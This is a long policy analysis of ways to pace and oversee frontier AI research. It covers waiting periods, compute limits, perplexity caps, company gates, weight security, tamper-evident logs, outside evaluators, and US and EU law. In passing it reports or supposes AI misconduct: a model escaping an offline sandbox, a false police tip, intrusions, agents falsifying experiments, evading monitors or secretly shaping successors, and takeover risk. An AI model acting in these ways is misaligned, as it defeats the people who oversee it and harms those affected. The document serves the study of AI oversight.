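The exemption for safety work is harder to fix. Letting the new model help find its own faults makes sense, since the delay is meant for finding them. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. Outside evaluators could check those decisions, but they would also find it hard to separate safety work from other research.

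Fourteen days is also much shorter than the 72 days Anthropic took to find Claude's false tip to the police, or the roughly three months it took to find the earliest of the first three intrusions. A 90-day wait would have been long enough to find the tip, and roughly long enough to find the intrusion, if Anthropic had used the model in the same way during the wait. If it had kept the model idle, there might have been no incidents to find.

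### Older models or less computing power

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes stronger limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The group calls its ideas tentative and recommends starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models.

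One way to resume would be to let a company do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If Alder finished training in January, it could not help with research until October. Staff could use older models in the meantime, so research would never have to stop, but each better model would have to wait nine months before it could speed research up. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its goals.

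The project argues that people who doubt the loop should find this rule easier to accept. If new models hardly speed up research, as DeepMind reported in October, developers lose little by using older ones. The rule has a large effect if new models speed up research greatly. Auditors would need to judge whether a model was doing AI research, which the project thinks is feasible with some practice.

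The rule could produce what the project calls a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets a model before the company uses it to build successors. The gap is now usually positive, and was about four months for Anthropic's first Mythos-class models. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic could have used them for capabilities research about three and a half months before the public had access, and with a 90-day wait, about one month before. With a nine-month wait, the public would have had access about five months before Anthropic could use them this way. A negative gap would give society some time to notice a model's effects and adapt before that model sped up the next one. Delaying public release would shorten that time, and a nine-month delay would eliminate it.

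Another option would limit computing power instead of the age of models. A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. It would still earn money from its existing models. The project would forbid the company to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, to stop it from getting research done through its customers.

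The company would also have to publish its safety work. This avoids much of the argument about what counts as safety, because a company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. But the company might also keep its best algorithms out of the published experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The project therefore suggests starting with about 5 per cent and raising the share if the system works.

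The project modelled both options. For the shares, it assumed that the limits begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, and that the published safety work helps capabilities as much as 5 per cent more computing power would. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress than the shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. The project prefers slower progress later, because it thinks the risk is greater then and more capable models can help with safety research. The modelled situation has never happened, so the direction of the difference is more useful than any exact date.

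The project's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. For illustration, the project assumes that moving at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the US ahead of China. With three companies, that would mean a limit of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. No existing method can measure this risk that precisely, and the project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

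In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a different rule (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, and that no company would gain too much power. The first claim is weaker than the second, because a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would move the frontier. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement, and offered the idea as a challenge to companies that say they do.

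### A limit on capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, instead of how fast it improves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. At the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the models do.

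A waiting period slows progress but lets it continue indefinitely. A cap would let a company advance at full speed until it reached the limit, then make it stop until it met the conditions. The cap would therefore cover even models that nobody outside the company ever used, but it would require a measure that applies to every company's models.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the basis for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay published in November. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. For each token, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

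L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The last column below converts Pachocki's figures into the typical probability of the right token, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

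| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as this number falls, and that nobody can predict which ones. He thinks AI could make a sudden series of discoveries about pre-training, as it has in mathematics, as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring work would probably not keep up. He wants companies to agree on a level that none will pass until they reach a definite milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He did not say what the first level should be.

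He also lists the measure's weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. It also misses improvements made after pre-training, which is a serious gap. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning, so a cap based on perplexity alone would hardly have detected it.

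Small differences in the score also matter a great deal. The mathematics model is only 0.06 to 0.08 away from Pachocki's next range, and a different choice of test text could easily change a score by that much. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, which outsiders cannot use to test other models. Microsoft's AI chief also says companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help with the first gap but leave more room for argument about whether a model had reached the limit.

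The proposals also differ on who would enforce them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies but do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the standards. Amodei wants a law instead. He welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, and his fifth principle also ties further progress to better safeguards. Altman called the cap a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

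### Is 14 days worth having?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Anthropic's offer of 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay a catastrophe by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits and because it may take fewer than six generations.

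His objection is stronger when the effect of older models is taken into account. Six waits would gain about 14 days in total, instead of 84, if each new model sped up research by 20 per cent, and 42 days if each doubled its speed.

Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and an experiment, and says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. That is a fair defence of the delay as a trial, because Anthropic can find out which work staff try to exempt, how much research slows down and what people discover about a model in its first two weeks. But it does little to justify 14 days as protection. The six-week delay to pre-training is three times as long and comes before the new model exists.

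Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei wants a longer wait but will not adopt it unless competitors must do the same. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects the premise because he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and he considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

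### Rivals and regulators

Others object that the wait would set a company back too far. Amodei himself called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waited alone, a competitor that did not wait could overtake it and set the pace. A law would remove this disadvantage against other US companies, but not against foreign ones. President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up.

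How much of its lead the US would give up depends on how much the delay slows research. If each 90-day delay set research back by the full 90 days, two delays would use up a six-month lead over China. If staff kept working with a slightly older model and each delay set research back by 15 days, it would take twelve delays. People who say the rule is too weak and people who say it slows research too much therefore cannot both be right about the same version of it.

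The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted completely, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. It adds that US companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on chips, chip-making equipment and remote access to data centres. These replies support a temporary slowdown while the US is ahead, but give much less support to one that continues for years without China.

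Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, distrusts the regulator more than the models. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects the large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write rules that keep others out.

A waiting period is less exposed to this danger than most alternatives, because officials can count days without judging whether a company is careful or its model is safe. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that limits on computing power apply to every frontier company equally and make favouritism easier to detect than risk assessments do. The wait would also mainly delay the companies with the best models, so it would not obviously protect them from smaller ones. But Amodei's version would let an agency extend the period substantially,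 and an official could use that power to punish a company. Congress could set a maximum length, but a dangerous model might then become available for research before anyone had fixed it.

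## How can developers be made to keep to the stages?

Gates, waiting periods and circuit breakers protect people only if a company keeps to them when it would rather not. Whether it does depends partly on who reviews its models internally and who can overrule the reviewers.

### OpenAI's gates

The process OpenAI published in November 2026 has two gates, one before staff use and one before release. At both, OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model, because a model may be safe enough in a sealed sandbox but not on an employee's computer.

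OpenAI now requires safety cases as part of this process. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that they can inform decisions about internal use as well as release. A safety case typically divides a main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For Alder, the invented model, the main claim might be that fifty engineers can use it without serious harm. The supporting claims might be that Alder rarely tries to get round restrictions, that monitors catch most attempts, and that its permissions limit the damage from the rest. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately. One false claim can undermine the whole argument, as happened in September 2026 when an OpenAI model reached the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline.

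During training, OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on containment. It tests this by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists initial guidelines for safety cases at this stage, which cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI also measures how easy each model is to monitor, because a model that writes in its reasoning that it means to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out.

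Once staff can connect the model to the internet and the company's code, the model is less contained, and the case for using it depends more on evidence that it behaves well. IT之家 reports that at this stage OpenAI focuses on stopping models from bypassing security limits, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

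*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's separate policy on severe risks, determines how early safeguards must be ready. It sets two capability thresholds each for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards during development too.

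OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the evidence under this policy. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, oversees the leadership. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's legal structure, the committee can halt releases. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay. But OpenAI's November account says only that decisions "may be reviewed" by the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so outsiders can't tell how many decisions reach either body.

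Companies can also put release dates ahead of warnings from staff. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI has since tightened its process, and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a model can fail it, though the company gave up little by withholding the model.

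### Internal use at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, relies mainly on publication to govern internal use. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, the report must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

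Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development and deployment may continue. If their argument for continuing depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models, they also need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

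Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to internal use in September 2025. The company already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached certain dangerous levels of capability. It now also reviews one before large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Suppose a new model, Alder, finishes training and could start autonomous research the next day. Under Google DeepMind's rule, reviewers would have to examine a safety case first. Under Anthropic's rule, the company could start at once with its own officer's approval, and would have up to 30 days to publish its analysis after concluding that Alder was significantly riskier than earlier models. By then Alder might have helped build much of its successor. However, Anthropic's rule gives outsiders an analysis to examine, whereas Google DeepMind's review is internal. Under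 both rules, the company decides whether its model has reached the level at which the rule applies.

### Locks and records

A company can also enforce its rules through its computer systems, so that a hurried decision isn't enough to break them. The model's weights are the most important thing to secure, because anyone who copies them can skip every later stage.

Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) includes security plans from October 2024. Under these plans, no employee would have permanent, high-level access to model weights. Someone who needed access would give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get another employee's approval. They would then receive only the permissions the job required, for a limited time. The plans also include decoy weights that would set off an alarm if anyone tried to copy them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier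 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reduced permanent access rights after the Hugging Face attack.

Requiring two employees to approve access to a model's weights can make theft much less likely. If one employee in a thousand would steal the weights, and employees act independently, only one pair in a million would both be willing to steal them. But if people approve 99 requests in 100 without looking closely, a lone thief will usually succeed. A second signature also gives little protection against a chief executive whom nobody likes to refuse. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to restrain even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

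Computers can also block unauthorised work. OpenAI's Control Room already withholds a model's output from any research job without a valid identifier. A company could use the same mechanism to enforce a waiting period, by blocking Alder from running on any job labelled as capability research until day 15. Anyone breaking the rule would then have to change a setting or mislabel a job, and either would leave a record.

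That record is useful only if the culprit can't edit it. One solution is a chain of hashes, the short codes that Anthropic uses to prove when it found a software flaw. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in Wednesday's, so they must rewrite every later entry to hide the change. An outside auditor who receives the latest hash every evening can detect even a complete rewrite, because the new log will end in a different hash from the auditor's copy.

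The chain can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that every action was logged. Anthropic therefore aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which logs of all critical AI development are collected in one place and AI searches them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The collected logs would need good protection because they would contain so much sensitive information. Frenkel and colleagues report that outside researchers found flaws at OpenAI that let them read employees' internal messages.

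### When AI agents do most of the work

AI systems doing the research may soon outnumber the people who run these controls. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for that situation, developed after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries.

They define two thresholds. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its research productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that coding takes half of research time and agents make it eight times as fast. Losing the agents would then cut research speed by 44 per cent. If laying off half of those engineers and researchers would cut it by 50 per cent, the company is just below the threshold.

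Clymer and colleagues recommend that people at that point should still understand in detail how the company trains and tests its models. People should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence without a strong reason to trust those systems, because a misaligned agent could falsify an experiment or fail to report another model's behaviour. The company should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for example to start an unauthorised training run or look for ways around the monitors.

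The second threshold is more speculative, and Clymer and colleagues accept that companies may never reach it. At this level, agents could quickly improve themselves or other systems until they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. To do this, they would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before reaching this threshold, developers should be able to stop people and AI systems from stealing their software. They should also quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risk, including one found in a model only staff can use.

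These recommendations are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action. They warned in 2025 that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare. A company that began preparing them only as it neared the first threshold would probably finish too late.

### Why companies loosen their own rules

A company can easily promise to stop while dangerous models are years away. The promise becomes harder to keep when such a model is nearly ready, and the company can usually rewrite it. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example.

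The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

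The early changes were small, and some were sensible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

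Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Anthropic had still not fully defined ASL-4. The policy described ASL-4's capability thresholds in general terms but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the company had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The company had published that change, but readers had to compare versions of the policy to see that the promise was gone.

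The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it calls its plans for better safeguards public goals rather than hard commitments. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

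Whether this argument holds depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose Anthropic's work adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a less careful rival's adds 2. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from 3 points to 2. A pause makes things worse only if the rival gains enough customers, money or staff to raise the risk it adds above 3 points. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

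The critics' main complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust any future promise, including one to slow down together. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had allowed for changes if other developers did not make similar commitments. But the employee accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

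OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The thresholds date largely from 2023, which is a good reason to update them, but they will never stop a model if OpenAI changes them whenever a model reaches them.

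Anthropic still promises to delay as necessary if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The leading companies are only months apart, so the second condition may never be met. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could also pause whenever it saw fit. It did so in November, pausing the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore be cautious without a binding promise, but outsiders can't rely on it to be.

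A company could bind itself more tightly by announcing every loosening of its rules six months before the change takes effect. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

### What outsiders can see

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that calls for outside checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that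 the companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and that their board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027.

Anthropic has given METR, an outside evaluator, unusually deep access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

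Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

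The companies also choose their own evaluators. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy excludes organisations with a financial stake in the company and requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice. These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be chosen again still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, although Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment but will start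 with a single large training run.

Limits on talking to employees may matter as much as limits on reading documents. NPR, the US public radio network, reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

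Employees can reveal problems an auditor would not know to ask about. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But speaking to outsiders remains risky in the industry. thezvi notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were fair, they may make colleagues less willing to talk.

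Audits of computing power depend less on people being candid. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. An auditor could add up the chip-hours in the logs of authorised jobs and compare the total with the data centre's records of electricity use. A gap of 1 per cent would be 24,000 chip-hours a day, equivalent to 1,000 chips running around the clock. That is too little computing power for a frontier training run, but enough for many small experiments. The auditor would also need to know what the authorised jobs were for.

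### A hard case for an auditor

Suppose Alder is on day five of a 14-day wait like Anthropic's, which exempts safety work. An engineer on the safety team asks Alder to speed up a program that grades transcripts. Her team uses the program to look for misbehaviour, but the training team also uses it to decide which answers to reward in reinforcement learning. The faster version would save the safety team 100 chip-hours a day and the training team 900.

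An auditor who judges the task by its purpose will exempt it, because the engineer does want to catch misbehaviour. The task's effect counts against an exemption, since 90 per cent of the benefit goes to capability research. Purpose is easy to claim and hard to check, so the auditor would do better to ask who can use the result. The company's code records will show that the training team runs the same program.

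He could allow the task on condition that the faster version stays in a separate copy that only the safety team's jobs can run until day 15. Until then, all of the measured saving would go to safety. Engineers on the training team might still learn the idea from their colleagues, but they would have to write their own version without Alder. If the company can't separate the two uses, he should treat the task as capability research and have the previous model do it. The safety team would lose little if Alder is only slightly better.

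A separate copy would not help if Alder were looking for a training method that makes models follow instructions more faithfully, because the same method would also make them more useful. Kwon and Casper see the same difficulty in regulation, since using an AI system for research can be both practical work and product development. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, and Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify. A "sole purpose" test would quickly refuse the exemption in both of the auditor's cases, but it would also delay much real safety work.

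The auditor can't examine every task, but he can check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the tasks labelled "safety" were really capability research, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled task, though he would still have to recognise it.

### Which stage each law reaches

Three laws already touch on internal use, but none requires a company to get official permission before that use begins. Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026.

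| Law | Internal use | Outside release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Company reviews its own risk assessment before "extensive" use, then sends the state confidential summaries every quarter | Public report before deployment |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Nearly identical duties, for models with a link to New York | Public report before deployment |
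| EU AI Act and code of practice (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Probably applies once a company builds the model into a system for its own use; reassessment after a "material" change | Detailed report on the model |

Both state laws also require a company to report serious safety incidents, including those from internal use. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires developers to register. California makes large developers set up an anonymous reporting channel. It also protects whistleblowers, but the protection applies to employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents, so an ordinary engineer who noticed a problem might not qualify.

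Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, the first of which is scope. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so if fifty engineers try Alder in March and the company runs 10,000 copies by June, the company decides when the duty began. The EU's wording probably covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that important boundaries remain untested.

Reports can also lag behind changes to a model. A company might assess Alder in January, then retrain it slightly every day, connect it to new tools and let it direct other models. By March it could be a very different system, even though the company judged each change too small to report. When the quarterly summary arrived, the model it described would still be changing.

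Regulators also see little of the evidence. The two states receive summaries rather than test results and cannot independently check them. The EU code requires the detailed report only when a model goes on the market. Before then, officials may know a company's general procedures and hear about its accidents, but they learn little about an internal model.

States can also sue after something goes wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it comes too late to block a system from moving to the next stage.

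### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law by then. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

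The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, whose original version was introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That version would have let the government license independent assessors and suspend a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

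Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would be a strong control on public release, but it would not by itself restrict models that stay inside the company.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would intervene the most in companies' internal work. Government evaluators would work inside developers and test models before internal as well as external deployment, much as nuclear inspectors work inside power stations. The government could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The act is the least advanced of the three, since two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, have published it only as a discussion draft. The power to issue emergency halt orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures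 would take 18 months to start. A company that finishes a new model every month or two could train 9 to 18 models before then.

Penalties work only if a company expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. If skipping a waiting period were worth $1 billion to a company and the chance of getting caught were 10 per cent, a fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it. If an on-site evaluator raised that chance to 90 per cent, a fine of about $1.1 billion would be enough. Inspection and punishment can therefore partly replace each other, but a law with neither would constrain the company about as much as its own policy does.

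The companies are also trying to shape the law. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Amodei called for testing, embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement; his proposals were closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's draft.

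The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.
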